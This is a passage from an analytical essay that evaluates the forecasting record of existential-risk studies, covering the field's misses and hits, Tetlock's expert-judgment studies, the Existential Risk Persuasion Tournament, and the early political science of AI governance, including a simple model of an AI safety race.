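Infectious-disease specialists had warned about pandemics for decades, so the field deserves credit more for listening to them than for original foresight. Some of its less obvious observations were political. In the 2008 volume, Richard Posner explained that governments prepare too little for catastrophes because politicians have short terms and many other demands on their attention, and because each country hopes others will pay. Caplan argued that totalitarian states are slow to notice disasters because people are afraid to report bad news, but good at mobilising resources once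 their leaders act. In early 2020 Chinese police reprimanded a doctor in Wuhan for warning colleagues about the new virus, and weeks later the government locked down the city. Caplan considered China authoritarian by then and no longer totalitarian, but the mechanism was much the same.

The early warnings about AI are the field's best claim to foresight. In 2008 Bostrom and Ćirković thought that AI more capable than the human brain might be humanity's main long-term challenge, though they admitted that it was not imminent and that the concern was controversial. Most AI researchers then paid little attention to the possibility. In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No such catastrophe has happened, and the signatures don't prove that one will. But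 the field's philosophers and people close to technology foresaw, before most AI researchers did, that AI would become powerful enough for leading specialists to take the danger seriously.

### Totalitarianism and great-power war

The field also wrote about political dangers, and Caplan's chapter is the most detailed early example. Around the time of the 2008 conference, Bostrom told EarthSky, in *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, that despotism and social and economic collapse ranked high among near- to mid-term catastrophes. The Global Challenges Foundation, which sponsored *12 Risks with infinite impact*, stressed political violence and wanted an international body able to make binding decisions.

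Totalitarian rulers try to control almost every part of life. Caplan did not think the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century fell because the system cannot last. Defeat in war ended Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union and China changed course after new leaders came to power. Communist rule was most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were better, so the main weakness was succession.

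Caplan explained why succession is so hard in totalitarian states. If such a state has contact with freer and richer countries, its future leaders see that life is better there and lose faith in the system. If it cuts itself off, it falls behind and becomes vulnerable to foreign powers. A totalitarian world government would have neither problem, because there would be no other countries.

He expected that technology could help as well. Better surveillance would add little, since these regimes already controlled their populations, but brain scans might expose secret sceptics within the ruling party. Drugs or genetic selection might make people obedient, and life extension might keep a dictator in power indefinitely. Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years, and then last at least another thousand, at 5%. He also gave estimates under particular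 conditions:

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No condition | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same technology, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These numbers are consistent only if Caplan put the chance of world government at 20% or less. If *p* is the chance that the number of countries falls to one, that outcome alone contributes 0.25*p* to the total, which is 0.05. He could give no data for any of these figures, and admitted that the regularities of social science are less exact than those of physics. Still, he thought explicit guesses were better than calling every risk "serious", because readers could compare the guesses and see how new evidence should change them.

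In a footnote, the economist Caplan answered an objection from the philosopher Bostrom, who had suggested that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might use it to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would stop the country from keeping its monopoly for long enough. Nobody yet knows who was right, but the exchange is hard to reconcile with the idea that social scientists notice questions of power that philosophers ignore.

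In *The Precipice*, Ord treated great-power war as a risk factor because it could lead states to use nuclear weapons, build worse weapons or stop cooperating on other dangers. He judged its importance by asking how much lower the century's total existential risk would be if everyone knew that no such war would happen. *The Precipice* gave war more attention than the 2008 volume had, and it came out two years before Russia invaded Ukraine. But Ord discussed war in general terms and did not say where one might start.

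### What eleven cases can establish

The table uses the same coding rule for all the cases. Its last column covers the main rival explanation, which is the field's focus on extinction and other permanent losses.

| Case | Result | Main cause | Did specialists see it coming? | Does a focus on extinction explain the miss as well as disciplinary makeup does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 financial crisis | Missed: underweighting | Economic | A few economists did | Yes for Bostrom's 2002 paper, no for the 2008 volume |
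| Social media's political effects | Missed: omission | Political | Some legal and media scholars did | Yes, equally well |
| 2016 votes and democratic backsliding | Missed: omission | Political | Some saw the backsliding, few both votes | Yes, better |
| Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine | Missed: underweighting | Political | Some intelligence agencies did; scholars disagreed | No |
| Collapse of FTX | Missed: underweighting | Economic | Most investors did not | Neither explains it well |
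| Molecular nanotechnology | Missed: misestimate | Technical | A leading chemist doubted the technology | Yes, better |
| AI through large language models | Missed: omission | Technical | Few did | Neither explains it well |
| Pandemics | Caught | Technical | Yes | – |
| Advanced AI as a serious danger | Caught | Technical | Few did in 2008 | – |
| Totalitarianism | Caught: subject treated | Political | No test yet | – |
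| Great-power war | Caught: subject treated | Political | A long-standing subject | – |

Counting the results gives a two-by-two table:

| | Missed | Caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political or economic | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Technical | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 11 |

The field missed 71% of the political and economic cases and 50% of the technical ones, a difference in the direction the critics predict. *Fisher's exact test* measures how easily chance could produce such a difference. It keeps the totals fixed and calculates how often five or more of the seven misses would be political or economic if the misses were spread among the cases at random.

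There are 330 ways to choose which seven of eleven cases are misses. The number that put exactly five on the political and economic side is the number of ways to choose five cases from seven, times the number of ways to choose two from four: 21 × 6 = 126. In the same way, 7 × 4 = 28 put six there, and one puts all seven there. The probability is

(126 + 28 + 1) / 330 = 155 / 330 ≈ 0.47

So chance alone would produce a pattern at least this favourable to the critics almost half the time. Researchers usually treat a pattern as evidence of a real difference only if this probability is below 0.05.

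A critic could object that totalitarianism and great-power war don't belong in the table, since writing about a subject is not the same as predicting an event. Without them, the field missed all five political and economic cases and two of the four technical ones. Six of the 36 ways to distribute seven misses put five on the political and economic side, so the probability of this split by chance is 6/36, or about 0.17. The sample is too small for even this result to meet the usual standard for statistical significance. A defender could argue that Ord's discussion of great-power war covers the invasion of Ukraine. Counting the invasion as caught in the full table raises the probability to about 0.65.

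If the true miss rates were 71% and 50%, a study would need roughly 80 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The cases are also less independent than the test assumes. The financial crisis and social media may both have contributed to the votes of 2016, so a group that misunderstood one of the three was more likely to misunderstand the others.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

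Fisher's test can't correct a biased selection of cases, and critics usually start with surprises that everyone remembers. Suppose fifty political developments and ten technical ones mattered over some period, and the field predicted 80% of each. It would have missed ten political developments and two technical ones. Someone who collected only the misses would conclude that the field was worse at predicting politics, although its hit rate was the same for both.

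Defenders of the field can be selective too. Anyone who publishes a long list of dangers can eventually point to one that happened. Each of the four risk categories in Bostrom's 2002 paper included an entry for something unforeseen. Including these entries was sensible for a researcher, but they can't be used to score forecasts. A fair count would have to include warnings about things that never happened, and hardly anyone compiles such warnings.

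Hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate how predictable an event was once its outcome is known, also affects the coding of these cases. People who say the field "underweighted" the financial crisis know that it happened. If it had not, they might have praised the 2008 volume for not devoting a chapter to it. A better procedure would give coders the field's earlier publications and a list of developments drawn up by people outside the dispute, without telling them which side each case would help.

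### Extinction focus or disciplinary makeup

In *Existential Risk* (2013), Bostrom proposed *maxipok*, the rule that we should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Someone who follows this rule will study a recession or an election only if the event changes that probability. Economists who adopted the rule would neglect most recessions too, so a focus on extinction and a shortage of social scientists would often lead to the same misses. The clearest example is social media, whose political effects fell outside both the field's threshold and most researchers' training. The record doesn't show which of the two explains the miss.

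The field's errors on democratic backsliding and nanotechnology are better explained by its focus on extinction than by its mix of disciplines. An economist in the field did write about dictatorship in 2008, but his subject was a world government that lasts a thousand years. He knew that ordinary authoritarian rule was common and durable, but mentioned it mainly in footnotes. Because the field was looking for permanent disasters, it left out the kind of democratic backsliding that then happened in Hungary. Nanotechnology attracted attention for a similar reason, because a machine that consumed the biosphere would leave no survivors. A lack of political scientists doesn't explain why people believed that someone would build one.

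The field's focus on extinction fully explains why Bostrom's 2002 paper didn't cover the risk of a financial crisis, since he excluded even major recessions. But it doesn't explain the same gap in the 2008 volume, whose editors counted economic collapse as a possible global catastrophe and gave a loss of ten trillion dollars as an example of one. In 2013 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the crisis might have cost the United States alone more than that in lost output. Disciplinary makeup doesn't easily explain the gap either, since two of the book's contributors were economists. Robin Hanson even described how people might stop trusting banks and paper money, though as a consequence of some other disaster. The book may have lacked expertise in finance specifically, rather than in economics generally.

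Neither explanation fits FTX or large language models. Losing a major funder threatened the field's work on extinction, so people who cared about that work had good reason to check whether the money was safe. AI was already among the dangers the field studied most, so its focus on extinction should have helped it foresee which kind of AI would arrive.

The invasion of Ukraine is the critics' strongest example. A war that could draw in two nuclear powers is exactly what someone worried about extinction should study, and the 2008 volume describes its lack of a chapter on conventional war as regrettable. The field's literature still has no separate nuclear cluster. Disciplinary makeup explains this gap in a way that the focus on extinction does not, because more international relations scholars would probably have meant more work on how such a war could begin. It is less certain that they would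 have predicted this one, since many of their colleagues did not.

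## Forecasting tournaments and studies of expert accuracy

One could test whether political scientists would have forecast better than existential-risk researchers by asking both groups for probabilities of the same events and scoring the answers later. Researchers have run several large studies of roughly this kind since the 1980s. The one closest in subject to existential risk compared experts with superforecasters but didn't sort the experts by discipline, so the evidence on disciplines is mostly indirect.

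### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave a 70% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022 would score (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If Russia had not invaded, the score would have been 0.7² = 0.49. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25. Researchers average the score over many questions because a bad forecaster can easily be lucky once.

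Accuracy scores are averaged over many outcomes, but the field's best-known probabilities provide almost none. Suppose two people put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and 6%. If humanity survives, their squared errors will be 0.0001 and 0.0036, both excellent scores and nearly the same. If it doesn't, nobody will be left to score them. Even repeated observations would take millennia to yield a clear result. If the true risk were 6% per century, the chance of surviving 49 centuries would be 0.94⁴⁹, or just under 5%, so it would take about that long to reject the 6% estimate at the usual 5% significance level. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute notes in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that past events can't supply the missing data either, because the worst catastrophes have never happened.

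Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 66 sources of existential-risk estimates in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. They found that 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but few of those who offered opinions showed any sign of having had it. Beard and colleagues also criticize existential-risk researchers for repeating weak estimates when better ones exist. For example, one widely cited figure for super-eruptions is higher than most others, and volcanologists often consider it pessimistic.

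Specialists don't necessarily do better. Two groups of life scientists used the same model to estimate the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that containment would then fail. Their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

Beard and colleagues describe another case, in which an outsider's questions revealed a gap in specialists' thinking. The risk researcher David Manheim asked experts in infectious disease how likely a natural disease was to kill a billion people, and they disputed that this could ever happen. He asked what in their subject ruled it out, and then what properties such a disease would need. By the end only one of them still thought it impossible, and that person now had a reason, which was that public health services would always respond well enough. The experts would not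 let Manheim quote them because they thought that even discussing such events could hurt their reputations.

### Political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of whether people who study politics can predict it. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Most had doctorates, and they included political scientists, economists and journalists. Over nearly two decades they gave more than 82,000 probability estimates. A typical question had three possible answers, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

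On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave each answer a one-third chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. They clearly outperformed undergraduates who had read only a short briefing, but they were hardly more accurate about their own speciality than about subjects they followed as ordinary well-informed readers.

The experts' discipline made almost no difference to their accuracy. Neither did a doctorate, long experience, access to classified information, or whether they were liberals or conservatives, or realists about international relations or believers in institutions. Thinking style mattered more. Tetlock used Isaiah Berlin's terms to divide the experts into *hedgehogs*, who explain most things by one big idea, and *foxes*, who draw on many ideas and readily admit doubt. The foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did worst on long-range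 forecasts within their own speciality.

These results count against the prediction that groups with more social scientists will do better on the same questions. They also support the rival explanation that politics is hard for anyone to forecast. If political scientists couldn't beat journalists at predicting politics, existential-risk studies might have missed mostly the same events even with more political scientists in the field.

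Tetlock did not compare political scientists with philosophers or engineers, since every expert he recruited worked on politics or economics. The undergraduates in his study did forecast poorly, but the field's founders seem unlikely to have known as little about politics as those students did, since their 2008 book included chapters by a federal judge and several specialists in nuclear weapons and terrorism. If they did know that little, almost any attentive newspaper reader would have improved their forecasts, as the critics could argue.

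The critics could also accuse researchers in the field of thinking like Tetlock's hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything, instead of complaining about their degrees. Technological determinism, if researchers hold it, is that kind of idea. But a neorealist who explains every event by competition between states would be a hedgehog too, so hiring by discipline wouldn't solve this problem.

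Tetlock later found people who predicted political events much better. In 2011 he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a four-year forecasting competition run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. They recruited thousands of volunteers, picked out the most accurate 2% as superforecasters and put these in teams. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), good forecasters were set apart less by expertise than by a willingness to change their minds and take chance seriously. Tetlock drew this description partly from interviews with the superforecasters, so some of these habits may be just as common among people who forecast badly. Beard and colleagues add that the superforecasters' accuracy fell considerably on questions more than twelve months ahead.

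### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, applied these methods in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Analysts chose the experts by their publications and work history. Thirty-two of the experts worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, nine on climate change and 15 on long-run risks in general. Because these groups were based on the risk studied, a physicist and a political scientist who both studied nuclear weapons would have counted as the same kind of expert.

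Many of the experts were close to existential-risk studies. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters can therefore serve as a rough sample of capable outsiders, although they also differed from the experts in other ways.

The participants first forecast alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts, and the organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group. Everyone could revise their answers several times, and there were prizes for persuading others.

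These were some of the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction included a fall in population below 5,000.

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6.0 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
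| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute says that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the experts' estimate for extinction was seven or eight times the superforecasters' for both risks. People who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others. This looks more like a general difference in how people think about extreme events than a difference in what they knew about AI or nuclear weapons.

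Participants argued for four months, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think the participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their views, as people may do when events are too far off for their errors to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

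The tournament's format may also be to blame. Several participants commented on the announcement that the discussion was slow and tiring. One had waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the details by then. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unrepresentative. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, although he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

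Superforecasters and experts had money at stake and months to discuss their reasons, yet their forecasts ended nearly as far apart as they began. This makes it doubtful that discussion among staff from different disciplines would improve their forecasts. If political scientists and philosophers behaved the same way, a research centre that employed both would have to average their forecasts because it could not expect them to agree.

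The disagreement also mattered less in practice than the ratios suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar compared the answers about spending and found that both experts and superforecasters had given AI the largest share of any additional money or researchers, even though the superforecasters thought extinction from AI far less likely. The superforecasters put nuclear risks first only in a survey after the tournament, when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. That outsiders shared the experts' main priority is some evidence against the idea that the field's makeup distorts how it ranks dangers, although the participants chose from a list that the organisers had written.

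Nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2100, so the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards participants for predicting what other participants will say. People who did well at this gave lower estimates of extinction risk. But superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. The method is also poor at detecting blind spots, because someone who shares the group's mistaken assumption may predict its answers better than someone who has noticed the mistake.

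The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the differences between groups do. When the organisers surveyed members of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages, equivalent to a drop from 5% to one in 20 million. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought the wording had probably affected the tournament's participants less, because experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

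### The first scores

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Both groups had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
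|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Treating each of these four outcomes as a yes-or-no question gives an average Brier score of 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Someone who answered 50% each time would have scored better, at 0.25. These outcomes were among the tournament's biggest surprises, so the scores are far worse than either group's overall record. Still, the experts, who had closer ties to the field, were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters.

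On climate technology, superforecasters were more accurate than experts. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts had expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but only AI progressed quickly. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore reflect optimism about the technologies they study more than insight.

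The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is like the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles and was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between the groups, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

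The organisers also found no relationship between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were about extinction. So we can't yet tell from the accuracy scores whether the experts' 6% or the superforecasters' 1% is the better estimate.

Someone could still use the tournament to test the claim about disciplines by looking up the experts' degrees and comparing those who trained in social science with the rest. But even if the 80 experts divided evenly, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were large, at least about 0.6 standard deviations. The same chance of detecting a difference of 0.18 would require nearly 500 people in each group.

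Earlier forecasts also underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated the scores, and results on the MATH benchmark were at the extreme upper end of what they had thought possible.

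The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it concludes from recent test results that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. The institute published another round of results in February 2026, including estimates of when AI would match superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the full report differed greatly from the institute's blog post on this question.

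Experts and superforecasters have both missed the same kind of technological development for five years, which is close to the definition of a blind spot. A shortage of political scientists in existential-risk studies can't explain why machine-learning researchers keep underestimating progress in their own field.

### Social scientists on social change

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports the most direct test of social scientists' forecasting, which took place during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. Teams of researchers, in a project led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, chose which of twelve monthly US series to forecast. The series included support for each main party, political polarisation, life satisfaction, and racial and gender bias. Every team received the same data from January 2017 onwards.

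In the first round, 86 teams forecast the year from May 2020. In the second, 120 teams forecast the six months from November 2020, using newer data. The Collaborative compared the teams' forecasts with those of three simple statistical methods: the historical average, a straight-line trend, and a random walk, which starts from recent values and adds changes as large as past ones. In the first round, it also compared them with forecasts from 802 members of the public.

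Overall, the social scientists were no more accurate than the public. They did significantly better on four of the twelve series, and the evidence of an advantage was substantial only for life satisfaction. In the first round, they beat all three statistical methods on one series, a measure of openly stated gender bias. In the second, they beat all three on five series, all about racial or gender bias. On polarisation, the most obviously political subject, their errors in the second round were about twice those of a straight-line forecast.

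In half of the series, the average forecasts of social scientists and the public overlapped throughout the first year. Many teams seem to have started from the latest figures and expected too little change. So people with and without training in social science were often wrong in the same direction, which limits what a group could gain by mixing them.

About half the teams based their forecasts on a statistical model of past data, and these teams were more accurate than those that relied only on theory or intuition. In the first round, forecasts from theory or intuition alone were not significantly better than the public's. Teams also did better if they used simpler models, or if a member had published research on the subject or had entered a forecasting tournament before. Teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

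Interdisciplinary teams were also more accurate, according to the paper's abstract. The effect must have been very small, because simple models and tournament experience were the only features of teams and their methods that each accounted for more than 0.9% of the variation in accuracy. Publications on the subject clearly helped, but accounted for only 0.7%. Interdisciplinarity therefore predicted accuracy about as weakly as diversity predicted performance in the meta-analysis of working teams.

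The pandemic made 2020 an unusually hard year to predict, and social scientists might do better in calmer times. The Collaborative recruited widely but particularly sought social psychologists, data scientists and researchers on decision-making. Critics of existential-risk studies would like to see more historians and scholars of international relations, who might have other strengths. PsyPost reported similarly disappointing results from a separate project on psychologists' predictions of social change in *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists' accuracy in predicting societal change* (2023), but one of the project's researchers said the scientists were more aware of how uncertain such predictions are.

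The better teams were helped by data of a kind that existential-risk studies lacks. For example, nobody has 39 months of data on how governments behave when one of them is about to build a decisive new weapon. Social scientists who joined the field would often have to rely on theory and intuition, and forecasts made that way were no more accurate than the public's guesses.

### Answers and questions

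Cremer and Kemp expected a more diverse field to make more accurate predictions. Neither Tetlock's results nor the Forecasting Collaborative's give much reason to think that hiring political scientists or psychologists would improve accuracy. A director who only wanted better probabilities would do well to look at people's forecasting records, train the existing staff, take the median of their separate estimates and compare it with the trend.

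Social scientists might still help by raising questions that their colleagues would not have asked, even if they answer them poorly. Suppose a philosopher never considers whether elected leaders will dismantle their own democracies, and so plans as if the chance were zero. If such events happen 30% of the time, the philosopher's average Brier score on them is 0.30. A political scientist who raises the question and says 50%, without knowing the answer, gets 0.25. One who knows the true frequency and says 30% gets 0.21. Most of the improvement from 0.30 to 0.21 therefore comes from raising the question.

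The advantage disappears if the events are rare. If they happen only 10% of the time, ignoring them gives an average penalty of 0.10, while the political scientist's 50% forecast gives 0.25. New colleagues who raise many unlikely dangers and overstate the probability of each would make the field's forecasts worse. It is also uncertain whether social scientists would ask the right questions. The horizon scans had no comparison group, and Tetlock's experts answered questions he had prepared, so their poor scores are no evidence about what they would have thought to ask.

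### What tournaments leave out

Forecasters in a tournament can't lose points for missing a danger that nobody considered, because the organisers write the questions. The 38 questions scored so far were about bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI. These subjects are much closer to the technical cases in the historical record than to Brexit, FTX or democratic decline in Hungary, so the questions are a poor test of whether the field's misses cluster in politics.

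A question also needs an answer that people can check. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that tournament questions have to be clear-cut, and real situations seldom are. "Will the price of hydrogen fall below $5 by 2024?" is easy to settle. "Will governments lose the ability to regulate AI companies?" is closer to what critics say the field neglects, but two honest judges could disagree about the answer even afterwards. Organisers can ask about things that are easier to measure, such as the number of regulations or the size of a regulator's budget, but these may not show whether governments can still regulate the companies. Tetlock himself, with two colleagues, called tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk. Their report, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), appeared in the Future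 of Humanity Institute's own series and attributed the problem to slow feedback and the shortage of good short-term indicators.

Tournament organisers sometimes rely on one person's judgement to settle a question. One question in the 2022 tournament, due for scoring in 2030, is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts put the chance at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. Relying on Bostrom is a practical way to settle a vague question, but it means that the field's founding philosopher decides whether its most important forecast has come true.

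Funders can also affect which questions a tournament includes. The funders of the 2022 tournament worried that discussing engineered diseases might spread dangerous information, so the organisers asked about catastrophes from engineered and natural pathogens in a later survey instead of the main tournament. Most participants gave estimates, but the experts and superforecasters never debated one of the dangers that the field considers most serious.

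## AI governance research and the politics it had to predict

AI governance researchers study what states, companies and voters will do about AI, the subjects that existential-risk studies supposedly neglects. Political scientists have held senior posts in this part of the field almost from the start. If a shortage of social scientists caused the field's political mistakes, AI governance researchers should have made fewer of them.

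### Who built the subfield

Allan Dafoe was an assistant professor of political science at Yale when he took charge of the Oxford institute's governance programme. He put the group's size at "almost a dozen" in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to effective altruism. He wanted the group to draw on "the full body of social science and policy expertise", according to CISAC's summary of his Stanford talk, *Governing the AI Revolution*.

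In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) set out a three-part research agenda and compared it to planning a city. Research on the *technical landscape* is like learning the price and strength of steel. Research on *AI politics* is like working out what the developers, residents and businesses each want, and how they could end up harming one another. Research on *ideal governance* is like drawing the master plan.

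He listed four routes to catastrophe:

- Governments might use lie detection, surveillance and autonomous weapons to make totalitarian rule very hard to overthrow.
- Great powers might go to war because AI was shifting the balance between them.
- Someone might build superhuman systems that don't share human values.
- Competition might force everyone to keep giving up what they care about in order to stay wealthy and powerful.

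Only one of these is mainly technical, and Dafoe thought that one much likelier if companies and states were racing.

Dafoe thanked at least five political scientists: Kenneth Schultz, Duncan Snidal, Robert Trager, Baobao Zhang and Remco Zwetsloot. He also thanked Bostrom, Ord and Yudkowsky, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The institutes that followed were similarly mixed. Ben Garfinkel studied physics, mathematics and philosophy before turning to international relations. He became director of the Oxford group after it left the university and Dafoe moved to Google DeepMind. Trager went on to help lead another AI governance programme at Oxford. Jason Matheny, who founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has a doctorate in applied economics. Helen Toner, who later led the centre, studied chemical engineering and then security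 studies. These are only a few leaders, not a count of staff, but philosophers do not dominate the top positions here.

AI governance research added political scientists but kept much of existential-risk studies' funding and its focus on the worst outcomes. In the *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe thanked Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute for funding, and he wrote his agenda for people who "prioritize addressing extreme stakes". The subfield is therefore a useful test of whether the field's disciplinary makeup causes its blind spots.

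### A race without governments

Five years earlier, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled a race to build the first powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They worked at the same institute, but Stuart Armstrong is a mathematician and Bostrom is a philosopher.

In their model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

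Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

*s* = μ/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ is at least as large as *en*, cutting corners gains too little and every team takes full precautions. With μ set to 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

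| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. More surprisingly, knowledge does too, because a team that knows a rival is close behind will cut back on safety to stay ahead.

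Armstrong and colleagues drew on social science, since game theory is common in economics and international relations, but they left out government. Their model has no state, court or voter, and their suggested remedies are to merge teams, build trust and favour research where cutting corners gains little. A reader in the LessWrong forum thread *ai arms race* suggested adding a government regulator. The simplest version would be a law requiring every team to keep *s* at 0.9 or above. Two teams with full enmity and no information would then face a 10% chance of disaster instead of 50%. The hard part is predicting whether a government would pass such a law and whether the next government would keep it.

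Dafoe cited the model and then asked about the states it had left out. He asked when a government would treat AI research as a matter of national security, what legal powers it could use to control a company, and whether rival states could check that the others were keeping an agreement. The critics would expect this change after a political scientist arrived. It fits the prediction that political omissions should become rarer after 2017, although the institute was interested in politics before it appointed him. However, three common assumptions about politics show that asking these questions did not guarantee better answers.

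### Whether governments would act

Some people in the field expected governments to engage with advanced AI late or only a little. In October 2017 Yudkowsky, who has no degree, published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that no single event would make it socially acceptable for everyone to treat the danger as real, so people would probably keep waiting for one.

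Dafoe made a milder version of the mistake. In August 2018 he described questions about domestic politics, including public opinion, as "generally less relevant to short timelines", such as AI reaching human level within ten years. He presumably thought that voters and legislatures would react too slowly to matter by 2028. He did not think the same of governments' foreign and military policy, and called international security, the subject he knew best, potentially the most important part of AI politics. His training plausibly did affect what he gave weight to, though that training was in political science.

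Governments engaged early. In November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Britain held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there about AI's risks. President Biden had just ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

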